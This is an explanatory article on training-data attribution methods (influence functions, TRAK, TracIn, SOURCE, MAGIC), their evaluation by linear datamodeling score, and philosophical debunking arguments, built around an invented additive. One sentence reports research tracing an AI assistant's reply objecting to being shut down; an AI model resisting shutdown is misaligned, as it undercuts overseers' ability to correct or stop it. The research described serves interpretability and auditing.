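# How accurate training-data attribution must be to justify discounting a model's belief

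## What does it mean to trace a model's belief to its training data and discount it?

Training-data attribution means estimating how much each training example, or group of examples, affected a given output of a machine-learning model. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and its answers don't show which documents influenced them. Researchers use attribution to find mislabelled or poisoned data, debug odd behaviour and choose better training sets.

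Attribution may also give us a reason to trust a model's claim less, if the claim traces back to documents that are unreliable on the subject. People treat human testimony the same way. For example, they give less weight to praise for a restaurant once they learn that the speaker owns it. This is harder with a model, because we can't simply ask where a claim came from. We have to estimate its source, and the estimate may be wrong.

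### Beliefs, sources and dependence

Suppose a language model answers that a food additive called brellin is safe to eat. An auditor knows that the training data contain dozens of press releases from brellin's manufacturer and suspects that the answer comes from them.

A *model belief* is a claim that a model's answers consistently support, however the question is worded. The term implies nothing about consciousness. For example, "brellin is safe" is a belief of a model if its answers support that claim when users ask whether brellin is safe, whether it carries health risks and whether parents should avoid it. If the verdict changes with the wording, there is no stable claim to trace.

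The press releases are the *suspect source*, meaning a set of training documents thought to be unreliable on the question at issue. The source is defined as a set because a single document seldom has much influence. *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, Anthropic's plain-language account of its research, reports that a small fraction of the training data accounts for most of the influence on a typical output, but that any one passage still has only a slight influence.

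The belief *depends* on the press releases if a model trained without them would probably not hold it. We say "probably" because training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. The training data may include the releases, and the releases may contain the exact claim, without the belief depending on them, because the model may have learned the claim from something else.

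*Discounting* a claim means placing less confidence in it because its origin is suspect. It doesn't mean believing the opposite. An auditor who discounts the model's answer has no new evidence that brellin is harmful, and relies on whatever else is known, such as how often additives already on sale turn out to be harmless.

### How the main methods work

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that scores every training example by its importance to one numerical output of the model. An auditor therefore has to turn the belief into a number. A natural choice is the log-probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether brellin is safe, averaged over several wordings of the question. Most methods score a set of documents by adding up the scores of its members.

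The direct way to get such scores is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one example and measuring how the output changes. This takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model. Datamodels are linear functions that predict an output from which examples were in the training set. They use the same set of retrained models to score all the examples, but Park and colleagues note that fitting accurate datamodels may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of retrained models. Most practical methods approximate the effect of retraining from one trained model or a few.

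**Influence functions** are the classical approximation. They come from robust statistics, and they estimate how an output would move if one training document counted slightly more:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a document (such as a press release), f is the output of interest, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the model's loss on the document. It points in the direction in which a change of parameters would make the model predict the document's text worse. The minus sign at the front reverses it, which gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the model.
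- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. It shrinks the push in directions where the training data as a whole pin the parameters down, and enlarges it where they leave the parameters loose.
- ∇f(θ) measures how much the output changes for a small change in each parameter. It converts the shift in parameters into a shift in the answer.

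The result is a single score. Dividing it by the number of training examples gives the predicted effect of adding one more copy of the press release, and reversing the sign of that value gives the predicted effect of removing one. A large positive score means the release made the "safe" answer more likely.

H is hard to compute with because it has a row and a column for every parameter. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated it with EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's share of H from two much smaller matrices, one describing the signals that enter the layer and the other the gradients at its output. It then re-estimates the size of the curvature in each direction. With EK-FAC, the researchers could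 compute influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, though, and expected to have missed some passages more influential than the ones they found.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty, which is that the formula assumes training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. In practice, the method estimates how the finished model would shift if one added the document while keeping the model's parameters and other outputs close to where they are. Even a perfectly computed influence score is therefore indirect evidence of dependence, because dependence concerns a model trained without the press releases.

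The same work gives a reason to average attributions over several wordings of a question. Grosse and colleagues traced a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential training passages shared short phrases with the reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared its theme. In a small model, attribution for one phrasing of the brellin question could easily turn up documents that share its words but don't discuss safety.

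TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. It compresses each example's gradient by random projection, applies a standard formula for the effect of dropping one example from a logistic regression, and averages the results over a few separately trained models. In Park and colleagues' image and text classification tests, TRAK could match datamodels in between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing time. A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), finds that these shortcuts introduce large errors into the scores but still allow TRAK to separate examples with large influence from those with small influence. These errors are tolerable when an auditor wants to find the most influential documents, but less so when the auditor needs to measure how much influence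 they have.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced **TracIn**, which adds up how much the loss on the question changed each time the model trained on the document. The practical version uses a few saved checkpoints and, at each one, compares the gradient for the document with the gradient for the question. If the two point the same way, learning the press release also made the "safe" answer more likely. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this as assuming that the Hessian is the identity matrix, which means ignoring curvature.

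Press releases tend to be reprinted word for word, so a model's training data may contain identical copies. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the idealised version of TracIn almost certainly gives two identical documents different scores, because the model trained on them at different times. The checkpoint version gives them the same score.

**SOURCE** tries to combine the two approaches. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide the training run into a few segments and treat the gradients and curvature as steady within each. They then carry the effect of removing a document forward from its segment to the end of training. This suits models trained in stages. If the press releases were in the pretraining data and a later stage taught the model to be careful about health claims,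 SOURCE can estimate how much of their effect survived, whereas influence functions cannot separate the stages. The largest model they tested had 120 million parameters, far fewer than language models in use typically have. Other gradient-based methods have been used on larger models. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, retrieved influential pretraining examples for a model with 8 billion parameters.

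**Plain text search** ignores the model. BM25, a standard search-engine ranking formula, scores each document by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight and correcting for length. A search for "brellin" would find every document that names the additive, which is a useful start, but it would return the press releases and the independent toxicology papers alike, regardless of what the model had learned from either. Bae and colleagues note more generally that such similarity scores have no connection to what would happen if the documents were missing from the training data.

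### Three acts called discounting

If the auditor runs one of these methods and it ranks the press releases highest, "discounting the belief" could mean any of three things.

A reader can lower their own confidence that brellin is safe. This takes almost no effort, and they can raise it again if an independent trial next week supports the drug's safety, though that won't undo decisions made in the meantime.

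An operator, the company that runs a product on top of the model, can make the system hedge or withhold the claim. For example, it could add an instruction to answer that the maker describes brellin as safe and that independent evidence is unclear. The operator can undo this change too, by deleting the instruction, but people who asked while it was in force will already have received the weaker answer, and most of them will never hear about a correction.

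A developer can remove the press releases from the training data, or give them less weight, and train the model again. This is the only one of the three acts meant to change the model's belief; the other two change only what people do with it. It is also the hardest to undo, because a developer who kept the old parameters can go back to them but can't recover the money and time spent on retraining. The new model will differ in other ways as well, because the old model also learned harmless facts from the releases, such as what brellin is made from, and because a new training run never reproduces the old one exactly.

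### From an attribution to a discount

Whichever act the auditor has in mind, the attribution alone doesn't justify it. The argument has three links:

1. The attribution is right, so the belief really does depend on the press releases.
2. The press releases are unreliable on this question.
3. The belief lacks other good support.

The attribution can be wrong in either direction. A method might rank the releases highly because they keep repeating the additive's name, when the model learned the claim from a regulator's summary. It might also miss releases that did teach the model the claim. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a case much like brellin. They trained a language model on invented facts, so that it could only have learned a fact from the documents stating it. Standard gradient-based methods often failed to rank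 those documents first, and the methods that had started well did worse as more documents repeated the same fact in different words, much as the documents in a publicity campaign do.

The source may be more reliable than it looks. A press release can report a sound trial accurately even though the company has a financial motive to call its product safe. Reliability also varies by question, and the same release can probably be trusted on when brellin went on sale.

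The definition of dependence already covers part of the link about other support. If the training data also contain independent toxicology papers that would have been enough for the model to learn the claim, then a model trained without the press releases would still hold the belief. The belief therefore does not depend on the press releases, and the argument has already failed at attribution. The link about other support matters only for good support that did not shape the model, such as a trial published after training ended, or a paper too obscure to have influenced the model that would still convince a toxicologist who read it. In such a case the model may believe the right thing for a bad reason, and a reader who knows of that support has no cause to doubt that brellin is safe.

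The other documents that support a belief may also be unreliable. If hundreds of news sites copied the maker's press releases, a model trained without the originals would still hold the belief. Strictly by the definition, the belief would not depend on the originals, even though all the support for it comes from the maker. Defining the suspect source to include the copies solves this. Methods that add up scores for individual documents give little help in detecting such cases, because a sum doesn't capture whether either the originals or the copies would have been enough alone.

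Doubt about each link lowers the chance that the whole argument holds. In an invented example, the auditor is 90% sure that the belief depends on the press releases, 80% sure that the releases are unreliable on safety if it does, and 70% sure that the belief has no other good support if both of those hold. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, even though the attribution is the strongest part of it.

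## When does a belief's origin give a reason to doubt it?

An auditor who trusts the claim about brellin less because of where the model learned it may be accused of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true or reasonable by its origin. *The Epistemology of Genealogies* (McBrayer, 2018) retells the standard example. The chemist August Kekulé dreamt of a snake devouring its own tail and came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring, which he later confirmed by experiment. Anyone who responded to his experiments by objecting that the idea came from a dream would look silly.

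Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, describes how people use a belief's origin to discredit it. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if they are right about the disease, they would still need to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave to refute him.

McBrayer still accepts that a belief's origin is sometimes relevant. If you draw a marble from an urn without looking at it, and then learn that 90% of the marbles in the urn are white, you have a good reason to think yours is white, even though you have learned only where it came from. Similarly, learning that a belief came from a process that produces 90% true beliefs is a reason to think it true, and learning that it came from an unreliable process can be a reason to doubt it.

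The philosopher Maarten Boudry explains the difference between good and bad arguments from origins in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this against other countries' bans. The argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. When we have no such evidence for a claim, we can learn a lot about its credibility from its origin. Someone who asks a model about brellin and has never read any toxicology has no such evidence.

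### The debunking argument, premise by premise

Philosophers call an argument that uses a belief's origin against it a debunking argument. Kahane gives its basic structure:

1. *Causal premise.* Some process explains why the person believes the claim.
2. *Epistemic premise.* That process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
3. *Conclusion.* The person's belief is unjustified.

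The simplest off-track process is a coin flip. A more common one is the affection of a mother who would admire whatever her son did, or the dislike of someone who would find fault with whatever he did. Kahane notes that on some views of justification, a person can be justified in holding a belief formed by such a process as long as they don't know how they formed it. Once they find out, they can no longer justifiably hold it.

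For the causal premise to hold, an off-track process must do more than contribute to a belief. According to Kahane, it must explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for processes that do track the truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this does not discredit relativity. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, gives the example of a father who promises his child an expensive toy for learning how litmus paper works. The child experiments because he wants the toy, and discovers that vinegar turns the paper red. The toy is part of the reason he believes this, but so is what he saw in the experiment.

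In the brellin case, the model's belief could depend on the press releases even if the causal premise is false. The model might have learned from the releases what brellin is, and so been able to make sense of the toxicology papers. A model trained without the releases might not call brellin safe, so the belief would depend on them, but their role would be the same as the toy's.

Kahane notes that a debunking argument shows only that someone is not justified in believing a claim, not that the claim is false. Philosophers call such a reason an undercutting defeater, whereas a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. McBrayer illustrates the difference with a fuel gauge that reads "full". If you learn that the wire to the tank has been cut, you should stop believing that the tank is full, but you have no reason to think it is empty. If you learn instead that the factory fitted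 the float the wrong way round, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, you should conclude that the tank is empty. A manufacturer that would call its additive safe whether or not it was resembles the first case, because you should disregard its assurance but have no reason to think the additive is unsafe.

### What makes an origin damaging?

*Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* compares two cases in which you seem to remember eating a durian for breakfast. In the first, a friend tells you that she watched you eat it. In the second, she tells you that she watched you take a drug that causes vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. She has told you where your belief came from in both cases, but only in the second has she given you a reason to drop it. The paper calls the problem of explaining this difference the genealogical defeat question: when does awareness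 of a belief's origin defeat the belief, and why?

**Sensitivity.** One answer is that a belief's origin gives a reason to doubt it if the origin shows that you would have held the belief even if it were false. Brellin fits this test well, since the manufacturer would probably have issued the same press releases about a harmful additive. *Genealogy of Belief*, a set of lecture notes by Srinivasan (2015), sets out the argument and its difficulties. The main difficulty is that the test counts against too many beliefs. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland, 2022) quotes an example from the philosopher Roger White. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match, and is justified in rejecting the theory that someone planted all of it. But if that theory were true, the jury would have the same evidence and would still reject it.

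**Reliability.** Another answer is that a belief's origin gives a reason to doubt it if the process that produced it often produces false beliefs. Srinivasan discusses a similar idea called safety. A belief is safe if the person could not have had a false belief in a relevantly similar case. For example, a boy who guesses that 9 + 8 = 17 has a true but unsafe belief, because he would get the next sum wrong. Deciding which cases are relevantly similar is difficult.

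A source's reliability can also mislead when most claims of that kind are true anyway. Suppose brellin's manufacturer sells 20 additives and calls all of them safe, and 19 of them are. Its safety claims are 95% reliable, but anyone who knew that 19 of the 20 were harmless could be just as confident about brellin without reading the manufacturer's press releases. The releases add no evidence, because the manufacturer calls the harmful additive safe too. McBrayer makes the general point that a source uncorrelated with the truth doesn't change the probability of a claim. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the source is more likely to call an additive safe when it is safe than when it isn't.

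Some philosophers hold that a belief's origin gives a reason to doubt it if it shows that the belief has no explanatory connection with the facts. For example, a drug might explain someone's memory of durian without any durian being involved. Richard Joyce, whom Egeland discusses, thinks that a belief loses its justification once we can explain it completely without assuming that it is true. Egeland reports two counterexamples from Shaun Nichols. Your present intentions completely explain your belief that you will go to work at 8 tomorrow, yet the belief is still justified. The chemist Lavoisier believed that heat is a fluid called caloric. His belief was false, so no good explanation of it could assume that it was true, but he may still have had good evidence for it.

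Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke proposed a more careful version, under which you should suspend a belief if you think it neither explains nor is explained by any facts in its domain. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* objects that some people reasonably believe there are no unicorns while denying that the world contains negative facts, such as a fact of there being no unicorns. The proposal would make it irrational to hold both views. Korman and Locke have since replaced it with a different explanatory account.

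In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has some influence like this, and most are harmless. In her view, learning of one matters when it is evidence that you have made a mistake. Her Good Independent Reason Principle requires that evidence to be independent of the belief in question. Otherwise, someone whom a hypnotist had convinced that Portland is the capital of Maine could reason that, since Portland is the capital, the hypnotist must have taught them the truth.

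Egeland doubts that any single test covers every successful debunking argument, and thinks each argument must show what is wrong with the particular origin it cites. That seems right, and it means an auditor doesn't have to choose a single test. If the manufacturer would have praised brellin whether or not it was safe, and the model got its belief only from the manufacturer, then the belief is insensitive to the truth, brellin's safety does not explain it, and the auditor has independent reason to distrust it.

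### Does learning of an influence add anything?

Some philosophers think these arguments show much less than they seem to. They most often cite the case of G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found it disturbing that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

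Ronald Dworkin would have told Cohen not to worry. As Vavova presents this view, Cohen should drop his belief if he has no good reasons for it, whatever its history. If he does have good reasons, thinking about Oxford doesn't weaken them, and he was lucky to study where people taught them.

Roger White objects that an influence on a belief is not itself a reason to doubt it. His *You just believe that because* (2010) begins by distinguishing two meanings of "because". If he says he believes his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, he gives both the cause of his belief and his grounds for it. The accusation "you just believe that because you went to Oxford" gives only a cause. According to Vavova, White argues that any force such accusations have comes from something else, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent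 people at Harvard reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, which he could have learned without thinking about his own education.

If an irrelevant influence were enough to defeat a belief, we would also have to give up most of what we think. Srinivasan adds that debunking arguments may undermine themselves, because their own premises about what knowledge requires also have a history. She concludes that knowledge requires some luck in where one's beliefs come from.

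Vavova replies to Dworkin that evidence of error is still evidence. If you find out that your favourite biology textbook is badly out of date, you should be less sure of what you learned from it, even though a publication date has no bearing on biology. Dworkin's position would let you ignore the book's age. White's point about disagreement doesn't cover every case either. Nobody disagrees with you about the durian, but the drug is still a reason to doubt your memory. White could answer that the drug matters only because it makes memory unreliable. That is a fair description, but it doesn't weaken the auditor's argument, because the auditor's objection to the press releases was always that they are unreliable.

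Another defence of Cohen holds that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion reasonable. If so, he could have been just as rational at Harvard, and Oxford's influence gives him no reason to doubt his belief. Vavova replies that he might still have broken his own standards, for example by adopting a view out of loyalty to his teachers even though it conflicts with his other beliefs. Learning that Oxford influenced him could be evidence that he did.

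Derek Parfit takes a position in between. Kahane quotes him as saying that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is neutral about whether the attitude is justified, except that it can undermine the argument that an attitude must be justified because everyone shares it. If evolution would have given everyone the attitude whether or not it was justified, their agreement is not evidence that it is justified. The same applies to agreement among news sites that all copied brellin's manufacturer. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little, because some beliefs rest on intuition alone and lose their only support once we explain the intuition away.

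The sceptics are right that an irrelevant influence on a belief is not automatically a reason to doubt it. Their argument works best for people like Cohen, who have examined the reasons for the belief themselves. It helps much less when someone knows only that a model gave a certain answer. That person cannot go back to the original reasons, as Dworkin would tell them to, because they do not have any.

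### When the bad influence is only probable

Unlike the person discussed so far, an auditor seldom knows what influenced the belief, because attribution gives at best a probability that it depends on the press releases. The closest discussion in philosophy concerns higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good your evidence is or how well you have reasoned from it. Christensen (2018) points out in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that courts can forbid people to judge their own cases, but thinkers often have no choice but to judge theirs.

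In an earlier example of Christensen's, someone solves a logic puzzle, feels certain of the answer, and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that ruins most people's reasoning about such puzzles but leaves them feeling normal. Christensen thinks the person should become much less confident, even though they might be immune and the answer might be right.

Suppose a drug may have impaired you while you solved a puzzle with four possible answers. To use invented figures, an unimpaired person gets it right 95% of the time, and an impaired person can only guess, which gives 25%. If there is a 60% chance that the drug affected you, your confidence should be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 25%, or 53%. If the chance is only 10%, it should be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 25%, or 88%. Your confidence falls by 42 points in the first case and 7 in the second, in proportion to the probability of a bad influence. This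 discount needs no special principle about origins, because it comes from averaging over the two possibilities.

The example therefore supports proportional discounting, but the size of the discount also depends on how confident you should be if the bad influence is real. That confidence was only 25% for the puzzle, but it might be much higher for brellin. Suppose that 90% of additives already on sale are harmless, so you should be 90% confident even if the model's answer depends on the press releases, and 95% confident if it doesn't. A 60% chance of dependence would then lower your confidence only from 95% to 92%, a much smaller drop than the same chance caused in the puzzle.

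The probability should also take the answer into account. An impaired puzzler may give any of the four answers, but the press releases only push the model towards "safe". A "safe" answer is therefore slight evidence that they influenced the model, and an estimate made before seeing the answer would be a little too low.

Not everyone accepts Christensen's view of the drug case. Srinivasan describes Ben, who knows some premises and carefully completes a long deduction from them without a mistake. He knows that he usually makes a mistake in deductions this long. If he becomes less confident in the conclusion, he trusts a valid proof less than it deserves, but if he doesn't, he believes the conclusion while also believing that he probably made a mistake in reaching it. Philosophers call this conflict epistemic akrasia, and they disagree about which belief should be given up.

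The auditor doesn't need to settle that dispute. Ben has the proof in front of him, so his critics can tell him to rely on it. A friend who hears only Ben's conclusion, and knows how often he makes mistakes, has no proof to rely on and should clearly allow for an error. Someone who reads a model's answer is in the friend's position, so the case for a proportional discount is stronger for that reader than for the drugged puzzler, who at least remembers the steps.

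The probability that a belief depends on an influence is different from the strength of that influence. Kahane is talking about strength when he says that if evolution has shaped only some of our values, and we can roughly gauge how much it has shaped each one, we should accept "a proportional lowering of justification". Suppose one auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the model would not call brellin safe without the press releases. Another is certain that the releases supplied 30% of the influence towards that answer, and that the other 70% came from sound toxicology papers, which would have been enough to produce it alone. Only the first auditor has a reason to discount the answer, because the second has found an influence that the answer doesn't depend on.

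Yarandi asks what to do when the chance of a bad influence is very small. In one of his examples, Jane studies documents in a library for two months and concludes that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. She then hears that someone has replaced documents with forgeries in one of the city's 800-plus libraries. Yarandi thinks this is too weak a reason to give up her conclusion, but a good reason to find out more. She calls her library and learns that someone had replaced over 90% of its historical documents with forgeries before she started work.

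Discounting proportionally leads to the same conclusion about the first piece of news. If each library is equally likely to be the one, Jane's confidence should fall by no more than about an eighth of a percentage point. The phone call is still worth making, because it takes almost no effort and could change her mind completely. Yarandi adds that such a reason makes checking advisable but not required, so Jane would not be at fault if she never called.

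In another of his cases, Silvia is a historian of medicine who grew up in a communist household and considers herself apolitical. She finds documents showing that the Soviet Union contained an outbreak of plague, and a friend says that her upbringing has biased her reading of them. The worry is reasonable, but nobody knows how likely the friend is to be right, so Silvia can't use proportional discounting, which requires that probability. She would probably do better to ask a colleague with a different background to read the documents.

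### Good support after a bad start

A belief with a bad cause can acquire good support later. McBrayer borrows an example from Joyce in which you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Joyce thinks this discovery should shake your belief, and it should, but only until you check a history book. Kahane allows for the same possibility with Marx, whose skin disease might have caused his belief and then driven him to look for good reasons, which sustained the belief afterwards. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, where the bad influence also shapes the search for reasons.

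A person's belief may also be unjustified even though good reasons for it exist, because the person doesn't hold it for those reasons. The same is true of a model's belief that brellin is safe if a sound trial has found it safe, but the model never learned from that trial and merely repeats the manufacturer's claim.

However, a belief isn't in good standing just because nobody has found anything wrong with its origin. A driver who has never had the fuel gauge inspected knows less than one whose mechanic has tested it, even if both gauges work. How much a fruitless search should reassure us depends on how likely it was to find a problem if there was one. Ruling out one possible problem also doesn't rule out the others. Kahane makes a similar point about evolution, that a debunker doesn't have to rely on any particular account of how a value evolved, as long as some account of that kind is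 probably true.

Even if an attribution shows that the press releases had no effect, the model may have learned its answer from a trade magazine funded by the manufacturer's advertising. McBrayer does allow that a belief's origin can support it, as when a friend tests the fuel gauge and finds that it works. For brellin, that would require tracing the answer to a source such as the toxicology papers and having good reason to trust it.

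## How is the accuracy of an attribution measured?

An auditor who blames the press releases for the model's belief about brellin is predicting that a model trained without them would probably not call brellin safe. The most direct check is to train that model and ask it. Researchers test attribution methods in much the same way. They retrain models on altered training data and compare the resulting changes in output with the method's predictions. The main tests differ in which data they remove.

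### Leave-one-out retraining

The smallest change to the training data is to remove one example. If f is the output of interest, the leave-one-out effect of a document z is

effect of z = f(model trained on all the data) − f(model trained on all the data except z)

A positive effect means that the document raised the output. One document usually changes the output so little that random differences between two training runs can hide the effect, so careful researchers average it over many retraining seeds. A retraining seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data.

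Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. LoRIF, their attribution method, is a form of influence functions that compresses each example's gradient to save storage. The training set was 1,024 passages of text, and they chose 50 of these at random before computing any attributions. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out a different chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

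Li and colleagues paired the runs, so all 51 runs with the same seed started from the same parameters and trained on the data in the same order. Removing a passage left its batch with seven passages instead of eight. They then measured each model's loss on 487 other passages, which they call queries, and averaged the changes in loss over the seeds.

Each query now had 50 measured effects and 50 predicted ones. The researchers compared the two lists using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put their items in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Averaged over the queries, the correlation was 0.397 (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) for LoRIF and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients.

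These intervals are narrow partly because they account only for uncertainty from the choice of queries. Every correlation used the same 50 removed passages, and another 50 might have given a different result. Each passage also made up about a thousandth of the training set, a far larger share than one press release has of the text used to train a commercial language model. An auditor also rarely needs to know the effect of a single document. If the training data contain 40 press releases about brellin, removing one will probably change nothing, even if the belief depends on the 40 together.

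### Datamodels

To predict what happens when a whole group of documents is missing, we need a function that takes a training set and returns the output of a model trained on it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes machine learning as such a function. We can write it as f(S), where S is a subset of the training data.

A datamodel approximates f(S) without a new training run for each subset, usually with a linear function:

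f̂(S) = b + the sum of wᵢ over all examples i in S

Here b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is how much the output rises when example i is in the training set. To fit a datamodel, researchers draw many random subsets of the training set, train a model on each and record its output. They use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the recorded outputs.

An attribution method that scores individual examples also gives us a linear function of this form, because we can use its scores as the weights. This assumes that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, states this assumption explicitly.

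### The linear datamodeling score, step by step

The standard measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. It works as follows:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half the data).
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a query. Many researchers train several models per subset, with different seeds, and average their outputs.
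3. Use the attribution scores to predict the output for each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

For one query q, the score is

LDS(q) = Spearman correlation between [f̂(S₁), …, f̂(S_M)] and [f(S₁), …, f(S_M)]

If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation equals 1 − 6D / (M(M² − 1)), where M is the number of subsets and D is the sum of the squared differences between each subset's two ranks.

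Suppose, as an invented example, that the training data contain only four documents about brellin: two press releases, a regulator's summary and a recipe. The output is the log-odds of the answer "safe", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives that answer. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and positive log-odds mean a probability above 50%. The model trained on all four documents has log-odds of 2.7, or a probability of 94%.

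An attribution method gives the first release a score of 1.9, the second release 1.2, the summary 0.5 and the recipe 0. To predict the output for a pair of documents, we start from 2.7 and subtract the scores of the two missing documents. We then train a model on each of five pairs:

| Documents kept | Predicted log-odds | Rank | Log-odds after retraining | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
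| Both releases | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 4 |
| First release, summary | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 |
| First release, recipe | 1.0 | 3 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second release, summary | 0.8 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Summary, recipe | −0.4 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so the LDS is 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24), or 0.3.

The last row matters to the auditor because it shows a model trained without either release. The method predicted that this model would have log-odds of −0.4, or a 40% probability of "safe". The retrained model had log-odds of 0.6, or 65%, so it still leaned towards "safe". The regulator's summary had more influence than either release, but the method gave it a low score. An auditor who relied on the method would have wrongly concluded that the belief depended on the releases.

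Real evaluations use far more than five subsets, partly because an LDS from only a few subsets varies a lot by chance and tends to be too low. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) explains this downward bias. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, the paper's formula implies that a method with a true LDS of 0.464 would score about 0.39 on average with five subsets and 0.46 with 100.

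### What do current methods score?

Most published scores for language models come from GPT-2 small and Wikipedia passages. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 400 random halves of the WikiText-2 dataset, using 20 seeds for each half, for a total of 8,000 models. They tested EK-FAC influence functions on 481 other documents. When they averaged the attribution scores from ten models and the retrained outputs over five seeds, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.464.

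The table lists this alongside results from Li and colleagues and from Quirke and colleagues. TrackStar is the method Chang and colleagues developed for their 8-billion-parameter model. The gradient dot product ignores curvature, and RepSim only compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

| Method | Evaluation | LDS on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Quirke and colleagues | 0.983 |
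| EK-FAC, ten models | Vary and colleagues | 0.464 |
| EK-FAC | Li and colleagues | 0.394 |
| SOURCE | Quirke and colleagues | 0.387 |
| LoRIF | Li and colleagues | 0.343 |
| LoGRA | Li and colleagues | 0.312 |
| TrackStar | Li and colleagues | 0.262 |
| EK-FAC | Quirke and colleagues | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Quirke and colleagues | 0.184 |
| Gradient dot product | Li and colleagues | 0.058 |
| RepSim | Li and colleagues | 0.010 |

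EK-FAC appears three times, with scores from 0.257 to 0.464, although the model was the same each time. The evaluations used different datasets and settings, and averaging over ten models probably accounts for part of the highest score. An LDS therefore measures how well a method performed in a particular experiment, and we can't assume it would be the same for another model or set of documents.

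MAGIC scores far higher than the other methods. Most methods approximate the effect of slightly changing an example's weight in training, while MAGIC computes it exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. The result is called a metagradient, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that a single metagradient gives predictions for every possible subset of the data.

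Ilyas and Engstrom designed MAGIC to predict how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. They fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so only the examples included vary between runs. The auditor's question about dependence is slightly different, because it is about what a model trained without the press releases would *probably* believe, whatever its seed. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds would answer that question too.

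The greater difficulty is that each MAGIC query takes about three to five times as much computing as training the model. An auditor interested in one belief could combine several wordings into one query, but training the model once without the press releases would still take less computing. MAGIC also needs access to the training run, and the training procedure must respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard procedures often don't. Its advantage is that it covers every possible source, including ones nobody suspected.

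### Scores for larger models

Computing an LDS requires retraining a model hundreds of times, so researchers use small models and share the results. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) evaluates its method using the losses of GPT-2 models that other researchers had already retrained on 100 random halves of WikiText-2.

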